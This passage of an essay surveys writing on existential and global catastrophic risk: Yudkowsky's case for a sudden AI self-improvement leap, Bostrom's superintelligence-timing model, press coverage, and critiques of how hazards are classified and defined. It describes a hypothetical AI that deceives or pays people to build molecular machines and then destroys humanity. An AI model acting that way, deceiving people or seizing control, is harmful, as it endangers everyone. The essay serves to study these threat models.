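A mistake like this would matter less if people could correct it, but Yudkowsky thought they might not get the chance. In his view, an AI that could rewrite its own program might become much more intelligent very quickly, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

He compared AI self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies away, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. In Fermi's reactor each split caused 1.0006 more, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements,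 but if each leads to 1.0006, it keeps growing. Fermi's team had added material slowly and steadily before the reaction began to grow by itself, so slow progress in AI research would not prove that a finished AI would improve slowly.

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction explains how a leap in AI ability could happen but gives no reason to expect one. Physicists could measure how many further fissions each fission in uranium caused, but nobody had measured how many further improvements each improvement to an AI would lead to. If the easy improvements come first, that number will fall as the AI gets better. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate whether a leap would happen, though he thought it likely. He added that it was safer to plan for a leap, because the same preparations would also work for a gradual rise. That holds only if preparing for a leap does not take effort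 away from the problems of a gradual rise, such as deciding who controls many AIs at once.

A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky imagined such a mind working out how proteins fold and emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It would pay somebody to mix the vials that came back, or trick them into doing it. The mixture would form a crude molecular machine that could build better ones. He guessed that all this might take a week. An AI with the wrong goal would then destroy people because it could use their atoms for something else, even though it did not hate them.

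He made the same case at the Oxford conference, in a talk that *Lecture Abstracts* lists as "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card". According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, he told the audience that there would be no final battle with an unfriendly AI, nowhere to hide from it and no second chance. But he also called AI a "global catastrophic opportunity", because a friendly one could reduce the other risks.

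Yudkowsky thought humanity would need AI's help to survive. To have an even chance of lasting another million years, humanity would have to keep its total yearly risk of extinction below one in a million, and he doubted that human institutions could be that careful. He suspected that humanity would go extinct unless it became smarter. Thorstad left aside this possibility that AI might end the time of perils. It is a good reason to want superintelligence eventually, but a weak reason to want it soon, since waiting a century would make little difference over a million years.

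Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom on the order of inventions and added his own reason for wanting friendly AI before nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would produce extremely powerful computers, which would let people build AI that they understood less well but would not help them make it friendly. He also wanted researchers to know how to make AI friendly before anyone built AI at all.

### Joy's answer and the reply to it

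Reason pointed out that Joy had proposed another solution, that humanity agree never to build such a machine. Yudkowsky considered this unworkable. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Giving up a technology requires nearly everyone, because one group can break the agreement and ruin it for the rest. A research project needs only talent and money, and he thought raising $100 million would be far easier than changing politics worldwide.

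He also thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but AI is built with computers, which are in every office and many homes. If people kept building AIs, sooner or later one would be dangerous. He thought the only solution was for a friendly AI to come first and prevent the others from doing harm.

A supporter of Joy could reply that this plan also depends on everyone else, because it fails if a careless group finishes first. According to Yudkowsky, better computers help the careless more than the careful, so even a ban that eventually failed would give the careful group more time. Yudkowsky objected to proposals for regulating computers that only outlaws would then have them. That objection is fair if only careful groups obey the ban, but much weaker if a ban can slow both.

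Since then, Yudkowsky has moved close to Joy's position. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

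Changes in technology have made such a ban easier to enforce than it looked in 2008. Companies train the most advanced systems on specialized chips in enormous data centres that inspectors could find. Yudkowsky thought governments might control a few very expensive computers, but he expected any such limit to fail as ordinary machines caught up. Improvements in ordinary machines are still a problem for a permanent ban, though less so for a ten-year delay.

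Yudkowsky's other claims have a mixed record. In 2008 he warned that AI might come from powerful methods that nobody properly understood, and he gave neural networks as an example. Today's leading systems fit that description well. He also complained that AI researchers did not treat safety as part of their problem, which is no longer true of the field.

The sudden leap has not happened so far. AI has improved over years, more in some skills than in others, and researchers have studied weaker systems and corrected some of their faults. In 2020 the program AlphaFold became very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, which is a large part of the first step in Yudkowsky's one-week scenario. But it was a specialized tool and did not go on to the other steps. This is evidence against a leap from a low level of ability. It is weaker evidence against a leap once AI could do all of its own research,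 because the readings in Fermi's experiment also rose and levelled off several times before the reaction sustained itself.

### The patient and the species

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in 2026. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejected the comparison to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die every day.

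In his simplest calculation, people now alive have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it at once raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This does not mean that people should accept such a risk. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he allows for this in later versions of the model. Those versions often favour delays of months or a few years, and longer delays where the danger is high and falls slowly.

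These delays are much shorter than the 30 years in the earlier example, mainly because he counts different deaths. He considers only people who already exist, about 2.5 per cent of whom can be expected to die each year from ordinary causes. With 2.5 per cent as *p* and 10 per cent as *k*, the best threshold is a 20 per cent risk, so there is no wait. For someone who cares mainly about the species' survival, ordinary deaths do not count towards *p*, because new generations replace the people who die. He had already made a similar point in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of one part of the book, concern for people now alive favours speed, although Bostrom doubted that anyone should celebrate faster computer hardware.

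When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimize existential risk, but had left that for later work that might never get done. So he does not say in the 2026 paper whether he still thinks, as he did in 2003, that developing superintelligence quickly is best for humanity's long-term survival.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted on the website LessWrong that others would overlook this limit and use the surgery comparison to argue for going faster in general. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that concern for existing people might be one part of a more plausible view, but that he would not endorse it as the whole. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

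Bostrom favours some delay in many cases. He recommends moving quickly until the first system capable of superintelligence is ready, then pausing briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers can examine the real system. At other times, a brief pause would do little to reduce the risk. At the 10 per cent yearly rate of preparation used earlier, waiting 90 days would lower a 20 per cent risk only to about 19.5 per cent. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. It might come too early, push the work into secret military programmes or require a police state to enforce it.

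Near-superintelligent AI could also make the wait more dangerous, for instance by helping people design biological weapons. Bostrom treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. But if AI creates these hazards, slowing its development earlier would reduce them too. Bostrom overlooked this in his 2002 argument about the order of inventions, because he treated the other dangers as separate from AI.

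## How did scholars and the press receive this writing?

Few scholars took up Bostrom's 2002 paper in its first years. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* had grown out of the transhumanist movement, and specialists in asteroids or influenza had little reason to read it. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed recent work on the subject by Leslie, Rees, Posner, Sunstein and Matheny but left out Bostrom's paper, although Matheny's work was also a journal article.

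The field was tiny. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,437 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk. About ten of them came out in 2010, eight years after Bostrom's paper, compared with more than 150 in 2023.

### Was there really more work on the dung fly?

Bostrom complained that few scholars studied human extinction, and at first contrasted this with the research on dung flies. The fly was a poor example, because its males compete for mates in the open, on cowpats, which makes it useful to biologists testing theories of sexual selection. He later used dung beetles and snowboarding instead. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called his complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", since every topic has somebody who makes it their life's work. That may explain why people study beetles,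 but it doesn't answer Bostrom's question of why so few studied extinction.

*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019), a post for the effective altruism community, checked the claim on Google Scholar in February 2019:

| Search terms, for work since 2018 | Results |
|---|---|
| Dung beetles | 1,830 |
| Human extinction | 449 |
| Human extinction, existential risk or global catastrophic risk | 940 |
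| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

When the post's author excluded entries that were only citations, the number of beetle results fell to 1,080, and the longest search on human extinction returned more. But all the beetle papers in a sample were about beetles, while many of the extinction papers were about something else, so the author still concluded that there were more papers on beetles. Jehn and colleagues' totals also suggest that most of the 940 results had little to do with the subject.

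Bostrom was therefore probably right about extinction as a separate topic, in 2002 and for long afterwards. The comparison is much weaker evidence about total effort. A virologist who works on pandemic flu seldom writes "existential risk" in a paper, and governments probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles.

### Reviews of Rees and Posner

Rees reached many more readers than Bostrom, and much of the attention went to his odds of 50 per cent, which were easier to repeat than his argument about what small groups will be able to do. Tickell's review quoted the odds, and in 2008 Reason was still summing up the book by that figure.

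Posner's critics mostly attacked his numbers. In *Risky Business*, a review for *Slate*, Rosen (2004) noted that Posner himself called his figures for a collider disaster arbitrary. After his calculations, Posner suggested simply telling Congress that giving up benefits of about $2.1 billion would remove a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the world, and Rosen asked what the calculations had been for. He thought people see risks differently because they care about different things, so only politics can settle disputes about risk. He accused Posner of contempt for democracy and of wanting to hand decisions to experts, for instance in a "science court" that would review dangerous research.

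Posner's plain statement to Congress seems a fairly good answer to this, because it gives politicians the estimates and leaves the choice to them. One of Rosen's own examples also supports Posner's method. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government considered searching travellers' records for patterns like those of the 19 hijackers. A system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 300 million travellers would accuse three million innocent people. Even if it also caught 19 terrorists, only about one in 160,000 of those flagged would be a terrorist. Civil libertarians used such calculations to help defeat the plan, which shows that cost-benefit analysis can work within politics.

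Rosen also disputed Posner's view that people ignore strange dangers, pointing out that they exaggerate vivid ones. In one poll after the attacks, people put their chance of being hurt by terrorists within a year at 20 per cent. Rosen said this would require an attack of the same size almost every day. It would actually require several a day, because 20 per cent of Americans was about 57 million people, so the exaggeration was even greater than he thought. Rosen and Posner could both be right, because terrorism was vivid to people who had watched the attacks on television, while strangelets were unfamiliar.

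Other prominent reviewers were also doubtful, according to extracts on the website the Complete Review. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in *The New York Times Book Review* that Posner's proposals "seem calculated to parcel out irritation to everyone". He found the book repetitive and wondered why it had two pages on punishing computer hackers, but he urged readers to take its message seriously. In *The New York Review of Books*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz was unnerved by how confidently Posner drew sweeping conclusions from speculative calculations. Graham Allison, in *The Washington Post*, thought Posner's "heroic but arbitrary assumptions" made the conclusions unpersuasive, although Allison himself was willing to estimate the odds of nuclear terrorism.

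In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, asked how anyone can know that governments are doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how large they are. Posner had an answer for asteroids, because astronomers could estimate how often they strike, but he had none for colliders or bioterrorism.

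Fischhoff credited Posner with making readers add up small risks. About one car trip in five million ends in a fatal accident, but someone who makes two trips a day for 70 years makes about 51,000 trips, and roughly one American in 100 dies in traffic. A society that dismisses each unlikely catastrophe separately can likewise underestimate their combined risk. Fischhoff was less happy with the book's treatment of psychology, because Posner often gave weak and strong sources equal weight.

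Libertarians objected to Posner's remedies. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a review in Mises Daily, argued that the state was the real catastrophe, since governments had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. It called for an end to public funding for colliders, which no private company would have much reason to build, and proposed relying on private donors to pay for asteroid defence. Ending public funding might well stop the colliders, but the plan for asteroids ignores the public-good problem that Bostrom had described.

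### Reviews of the 2008 volume

Reviews of *Global Catastrophic Risks* were warmer, at least in the extracts used to sell it. Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, quotes *Nature*'s reviewer, who called it "a mine of peer-reviewed information on the great risks". *Natural Hazards Observer*'s reviewer found it very readable and described it as "risk assessment meets science fiction".

Baum's review, for the journal *Risk Analysis*, was more detailed. He complained that several chapters had missing references and that some were more authoritative than others. He also wanted a chapter on biodiversity loss and some discussion of formal methods for combining expert opinions, such as the Delphi procedure that Noetel later used for AI. But he was particularly glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support, and he agreed with what he took to be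 the book's basic message, that "nothing is more important today". Baum later worked in the field, so his review is better evidence of the book's appeal to people who would join the field than of its standing among outsiders.

### The conference in the news

Press coverage of the Oxford conference varied widely. CNN's *Humans and machines will merge in future* (2008), published two days before the conference opened, mentioned nuclear terrorism and asteroids, then moved quickly to superintelligent machines that might wipe out humanity. Most of the rest was about transhumanism and the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to be more machine than flesh by the 2030s. The IEET, which Bostrom chaired at the time, described CNN's coverage as "extraordinarily warm" in *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008).

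Readers of CNN's story could easily have missed that much of the programme covered familiar dangers. Bostrom gave a more conventional list in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, ranking nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics and despotism high among the nearer threats.

The magazine *New Scientist* published nearly the opposite story. In *The end of the world is not nigh*, Brooks (2008) wrote that "we may never have been safer". He began with bioterrorism, which Ali Nouri of Princeton thought was becoming less likely because a more centralized industry could spot suspicious orders. Joseph Cirincione said the threat of nuclear war was at its lowest for 15 years. The virologist John Oxford was worried about bird flu but thought governments were well prepared: "We can stop an outbreak for the first time in history." COVID-19 later showed how little such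 preparations could guarantee, though it involved a different virus. Brooks mentioned nanotechnology and AI only near the end, as threats that nobody could yet quantify.

Brooks presented this optimism as the meeting's conclusion, yet the median participant in the conference poll gave humanity a 19 per cent chance of dying out by 2100. The two are compatible if people thought the danger was low in 2008 but would rise later. Sandberg took that view in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, writing that the risks from biological weapons, nanotechnology and superintelligence were low then but likely to grow.

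Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, wrote the fullest coverage. His *Reason* piece *TEOTWAWKI!*, short for "the end of the world as we know it", began with Hindu, Maya and Christian doomsdays. His last dispatch led with nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and AI.

Bailey disclosed in all three dispatches that the Future of Humanity Institute was paying his travel expenses and had set no conditions. The money doesn't seem to have made him less critical, since he mocked Tickell as an old-fashioned prophet of green doom and called Yudkowsky's appeal for more research on friendly AI "somewhat self-serving". But it may have affected how much coverage the conference got. Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) was only a short notice, in which Bostrom called for cost-effective steps to make the world safer.

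### The Terminator

Bailey also reported that the bioethicist James Hughes, who headed the IEET, jokingly wondered how long it would be before "Sarah Connor Brigades" started shooting AI researchers. Sarah Connor is the heroine of the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network turns on humanity.

References to the Terminator films became common in the press in November 2012, when Cambridge University announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders were Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* listed only one subject related to robots, AI, alongside climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator above an interview in which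 Price worried about machines that are "not malicious" but whose interests don't include humans.

In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on LessWrong, a reader counted eight news stories out of 16 that had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 that mentioned the films in the text. Only the *New Scientist* story had no such picture and mentioned neither Arnold Schwarzenegger, the films' star, nor HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People on the site had collected these 16 from more than a hundred stories, so the true proportion may have been lower. Even Rees's article in *The Guardian*, which described the risks without any science fiction, had a header that mentioned the Terminator.

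The founders were partly responsible for the publicity. In the same discussion, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute described it as a deliberate and well-organized campaign for a centre that had no staff and was still raising money. He was glad that the term "existential risk" was reaching the public at all.

Sandberg thought such headlines encouraged a habit he named the "silliness heuristic". In *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, published in Practical Ethics, he argued that people dismiss a message that seems silly on the surface before finding out whether experts disagree about it. The habit saves time, since most silly-sounding claims are false, but it works badly for dangers with no precedent, because they nearly always sound silly at first.

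### Old prophecy in scientific dress?

A more serious reason for dismissing this writing was that it resembled religion. People have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and perhaps Bostrom and the others had only given an old story a scientific basis. Two speakers at the Oxford conference addressed this objection themselves.

Hughes spoke about millennialism, the belief that a great upheaval will soon transform the world. *Lecture Abstracts* lists four biases he associated with it: too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalism and messianism (the hope for a saviour). He saw the same biases in secular people who expect technology to bring paradise or ruin. He did not reject the subject, and thought that people who knew about these biases would recognize real risks more easily.

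Steve Rayner, who directed an Oxford institute that co-sponsored the conference, argued that prophecies of doom typically involve a force greater than humanity, such as gods, ancestors or nature. He said they also make a moral demand, either that people reform in time or that they build a better society afterwards. He thought modern warnings kept these features despite being presented as scientific, and compared them with medieval sects and the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members awaited a supernatural delivery of goods.

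Yudkowsky's account of AI fits this description closely, because it includes a superhuman power, a single chance to prepare and a promise of protection. Asteroid defence fits much less well, because it involves buying telescopes rather than changing how people live.

According to Sandberg, Rayner also theorized that groups that value equality tend to expect catastrophe, while competitive people who trust markets tend not to. The libertarian attack on Posner fits this theory. Posner fits it less easily, since he championed market economics but wrote a book about catastrophes. He is much better described by another group in Sandberg's summary, technocrats, who like to reduce uncertainty until their own methods work.

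Dave Frame, of Oxford's Centre for the Environment, gave Brooks a more mundane explanation, that scientists get disproportionate funding, publications and political attention for studying spectacular disasters instead of likelier, duller ones. This may have been true of climate science, but it hardly explains why anyone studied human extinction in 2008, when few people were publishing on it.

None of these explanations shows that a warning is false, though a resemblance to prophecy is a good reason to check the evidence carefully. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Their warning matched Rayner's pattern, since it involved a force of nature and a demand that people change their behaviour, but it was right. Governments banned most of the gases, and the layer is recovering.

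At the conference, Yudkowsky answered that people should treat the end of the world as an engineering problem. To reach the Moon, they had to think of it as a place to land a spacecraft instead of a subject for wondrous tales. This advice is sensible, but a false prophet could also claim to follow it. A better test is whether the person giving a warning describes a mechanism that others can examine, gives a probability, and would revise the warning if the evidence changed.

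The astronomers passed this test easily. They estimated how often large asteroids strike, searched for them, and became less worried as the search went on. In 2008 David Morrison of NASA told the conference that no asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs was on its way. Rees's bet also passed because it named an event, a deadline and a stake, although its terms turned out to be badly incomplete. Posner's probabilities were often weak, but he showed his working, which allowed Parson to find the arithmetical error in it.

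Bostrom's 25 per cent estimate is harder to assess because he gave no deadline and no calculation. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI gave no overall probability, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities would leave little time to check his prediction before it came true. But he described a mechanism that researchers can test.

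## Does it help to treat such different hazards as one category?

Writers in this period grouped asteroids, viruses, wars and artificial intelligence into one category, although these hazards have different causes and, as Parson objected, need different responses. All they have in common is the amount of harm they could do, so the category is useful only if it lets people do something they could not do by studying each hazard separately.

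### What the category makes possible

Comparing hazards on one scale can show that people have been answering different questions. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, put the chance that a giant volcanic eruption will cause an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster office and the International Science Council, contrasts this with a 2022 estimate by Mani and Cassidy that the chance of an eruption that threatens civilization is as high as 1 in 6. The two estimates are compatible, because civilization could recover from most such eruptions, and a government planning for this century needs both. Sundaram and Mani fear that figures like Ord's discourage spending on volcanoes.

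Comparing hazards also shows which ones are neglected. The Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit, covered five risks in its report for 2026. According to a summary by the World Academy of Art and Science, the foundation found that countries coordinate their response to asteroids but have nothing comparable for tipping points in the climate and other natural systems, although it considers tipping points a higher risk. Someone who studied only asteroids would have no reason to notice this gap.

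Finally, some measures help against several hazards, and Bostrom and Ćirković noted that food reserves are one such measure. The darkness after an asteroid strike, a giant eruption or a nuclear war could outlast those reserves, so *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2018) suggests developing ways to produce food without sunlight.

Suppose a government will pay for such a programme only if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of needing it this century. If the chance is 0.6 per cent for an eruption, 0.6 per cent for a nuclear war and 0.001 per cent for an asteroid, no single hazard justifies the programme, but the three together do. The same reasoning applies to Hanson's refuges, and to monitoring for unfamiliar germs, which could detect an outbreak whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate.

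### Who adopted the term

Bostrom's institute at Oxford opened in 2005 and has since closed. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Cambridge announced its own centre in 2012. The Global Challenges Foundation has published eight reports on global catastrophic risks since 2016, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025).

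Governments took longer. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires officials to assess such risks and plan for them. RAND (2024), an American research organization, assessed the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing written for the United Nations, covers the hazards most likely to grow into global or existential catastrophes.

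### How hazards combine

People who work through a list of hazards tend to imagine each one striking an otherwise stable world. Cremer and Kemp give an example where this assumption fails. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which looks fairly safe on its own. But if a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming the particles had masked would arrive very quickly, while people were still dealing with the first disaster.

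Avin and his co-authors proposed sorting catastrophes by three questions instead:

- Which critical system fails? This means any system whose failure could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form, from the climate and the cells of the body to food supplies and power grids.
- How does the failure spread around the world? It might travel through air or water, through networks that people have built, or by copying itself.
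- Why did people fail to prevent or limit it? The reason might be one person's mistake, a badly run institution or a lack of cooperation between countries.

If a large asteroid is heading for Earth and nobody has a spacecraft ready to deflect it, it strikes, and winds carry the dust around the world. The dust blocks the sun and crops fail on every continent, so no region has a surplus to send to another. Without another source of food, people start to go hungry within months. Some riot or flee, and workers stop turning up at power stations and waterworks. People who still have food then die for lack of clean water or medical care. Avin and colleagues warn that such breakdowns could do more harm than the original damage.

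The cascade from disaster to famine can be stopped at more than one point. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and deflection and emergency food production each have a 50 per cent chance of failing. The chance of famine is then 25 per cent. Cutting either chance of failure to 25 per cent would halve the chance of famine, so a government could choose the cheaper option. But only the food programme would also help after an eruption or a nuclear war.

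The same questions apply to quite different disasters:

| | Large asteroid | Virus that escapes from a laboratory | Computer worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | Food supplies | Human bodies, then health services | Power, health and security systems |
| How it spreads | Dust in the air | Copies itself and travels with passengers | Copies itself across the internet |
| What people failed to do | Deflect it or prepare other food | Train staff and enforce safety rules | Build systems that can withstand errors and attacks |

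A hazard's size can be a poor guide to its danger. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study of "pinch points", places where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other critical systems lie close to volcanoes. A fairly small eruption there could disrupt the whole world, even though the volcano would never appear on a list of supervolcanoes.

Lists of hazards are still useful. Scientists discovered nuclear winter, which is itself a cascade, by studying one hazard closely. Before anyone can apply the scheme to an asteroid, somebody has to work out how often large ones strike and how much dust they raise. The scheme can help a government find places to intervene, but it can't show which disaster deserves the most money because it contains no probabilities.

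Treaties and agencies mostly deal with single hazards too. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans germ weapons of any size. Sundaram and Mani report that countries have done much less about the shared weaknesses that turn a local disaster into a global one. This is a good reason to add the systems approach to the existing lists rather than abandon them.

Cremer and Kemp also object that ranking hazards by whether they could kill everyone tends to put poorly understood hazards first. Climate scientists have a great deal of data, so people can argue that warming alone would leave survivors. Nobody has comparable data on advanced AI, so nobody can rule out scenarios in which it kills everyone, and it goes to the top of the list. They say that a field searching for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They would instead ask how much each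 process adds to the total chance of extinction, including through its effects on other dangers. That is a better question, but answering it still requires a judgement about AI, and a lack of data is not evidence that AI is safe.

### Disasters that build up slowly

Most of the disasters in these books happen suddenly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses the term "decisive" for the usual account of AI risk, in which a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the alternative "accumulative" account, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have absorbed.

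Suppose a society can recover from any shock of up to 10 units, but accumulating harms reduce this limit by half a unit each year. A shock of 4 units does no lasting damage in the first year. After 13 years the limit is 3.5 units, so the same shock is fatal. Anyone who had looked only for shocks larger than 10 units would have missed the danger.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Faked videos and messages have made it hard to believe anything, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and people riot. Governments can't organize a joint response because nobody trusts them or each other, and regional conflicts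 grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilizations have often collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is so closely connected that a collapse in one region would quickly reach the others, as COVID-19 did. But those connections also helped scientists around the world work together on vaccines during the pandemic. The weakest step in the scenario is the last one, from worldwide chaos to permanent collapse, because Kasirzadeh shows how such a collapse might begin but gives little reason to think nobody could ever repair it.

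Critics might also say that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor them for early signs of danger. Monitoring would require thresholds, such as how much distrust a society can bear, and Kasirzadeh leaves these for later research. Until somebody sets them, it will be hard to tell whether harms are accumulating into a catastrophe.

The accumulative account challenges the usual examples of existential risk more than the concept itself. Bostrom's definition does not require a sudden disaster, and the category he calls "whimpers" covers slow ones. Ord's definition is narrower on this point, because he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work on disinformation or surveillance may also be reducing existential risk, even though they and the people who fear superintelligence often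 treat their concerns as separate.

### Whose idea of the future?

Cremer and Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres when they published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, so their criticism came from inside the field. They argue that its founders' "techno-utopian" outlook combined three beliefs: that people should use technology to become posthuman, that morality is about creating the greatest total well-being, and that the far future usually matters more than the present. Each belief is unusual. The second is total utilitarianism, which is only one form of consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism.

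Émile Torres and Peter Singer have warned that this outlook could justify almost anything. On Bostrom's smallest estimate of the future population, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who went by this calculation alone would accept a policy that killed half of humanity if it reduced the risk by that much.

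CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies in Heidelberg, criticizes Bostrom's wording on similar grounds. If an existential risk is anything that drastically limits the potential of intelligent life, a political movement that held back technology could count as one.

These objections to the outlook are serious, but much of the case for preventing extinction does not depend on it. Beard and colleagues point out that philosophers have also defended a duty to reduce these risks by appealing to social contracts and the duties of individuals. Others think extinction would be wrong mainly because of the suffering of the people who lived through it. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is wrong under many moral theories, but they reject the claim that the loss of future lives outweighs everything else.

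Bostrom also accepted that people have other moral aims, so his view does not require anyone to follow the calculation wherever it leads. Torres, Cremer and Kemp worry about what others might do with it. Cremer and Kemp note that fear of nuclear war helped to give the US president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is good evidence that governments misuse emergencies, but it applies to any frightening warning, including those about terrorism or climate change, not just Bostrom's.

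Cremer and Kemp also argue that the techno-utopian outlook encourages people to build dangerous technology, because it treats a permanent failure to develop as a disaster in itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same values. It applies Bostrom's argument from "Astronomical Waste" to AI and concludes that developers should go slowly until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 per cent a century. That argument supports a very long delay, but it doesn't support giving up a technology forever, an option Cremer and Kemp want people to consider.

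The 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon is a precedent for countries giving up a military technology. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and the treaty seems to have curbed further research. But changing the weather was probably much less valuable to countries then than AI is now.

Cremer and Kemp's complaint that few people chose this vision of the future is harder to answer. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 65 per cent of the publications in their search, and authors in Africa for 1 per cent. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on existential risk. Specialists in other fields are also unrepresentative, but this matters less when, like astronomers who study asteroids, they don't have to decide what humanity should become. Cremer and Kemp want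 a more diverse field and public deliberation about which risks are worth taking.

### Does Ord's definition avoid the problem?

Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It could be extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. His definition leaves out posthumanity and technological maturity, and he wanted people to decide later what humanity's potential is. They would first make the world safe, then spend a long time discussing what kind of future they want, a stage he called the Long Reflection.

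Ord's definition seems to work better than Bostrom's for a peaceful society that never develops advanced technology. If its people could still change course, they have kept their potential but not used it. Ord could say they had lost it if earlier generations had used up the fuel and minerals they would need to change course.

Cremer and Kemp think the old values remain. Ord devotes much of his last chapter to settling space, and he treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining why a good future needs farming. They also find his plan circular, since people can't tell what threatens their potential until they know what that potential is.

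The charge of circularity is only partly right. A student who hasn't chosen a career can still see that a serious brain injury would rule out most careers. Similarly, people who disagree about the best future can agree that an asteroid would destroy nearly all the good ones, as Cremer and Kemp concede. The difficulty comes when protecting against one danger rules out another possible future. Worldwide surveillance might prevent an engineered plague but make a free society impossible. People would have to choose between safety and freedom before the Long Reflection began.

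Cremer and Kemp add that a vague definition can hide a writer's values, whereas Bostrom's transhumanism was at least easy to see and reject. They also ask how much potential humanity has to lose before the loss counts. A formula like Greaves's can set a threshold, but someone must first assign a value to each possible future.

Even the meaning of "humanity" is unclear. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord explaining that he did not mean to exclude the value of other animals or of whatever might succeed *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns' *‘Humanity’* finds no clear agreement on what the word means in discussions of extinction and argues that its meaning depends partly on what people value about humans.

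### Where the limits are now

Recent definitions rely more on deaths and damage, and less on lost potential. Sundaram and Mani also discuss a stricter threshold that Kemp and others proposed in 2022, to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have lived through before:

| Source | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sundaram and Mani | Existential risk | Human extinction, or an irreversible collapse of society worldwide |
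| Sundaram and Mani | Global catastrophic risk | The death of at least 10% of humanity, or a change in its future course, with recovery possible |
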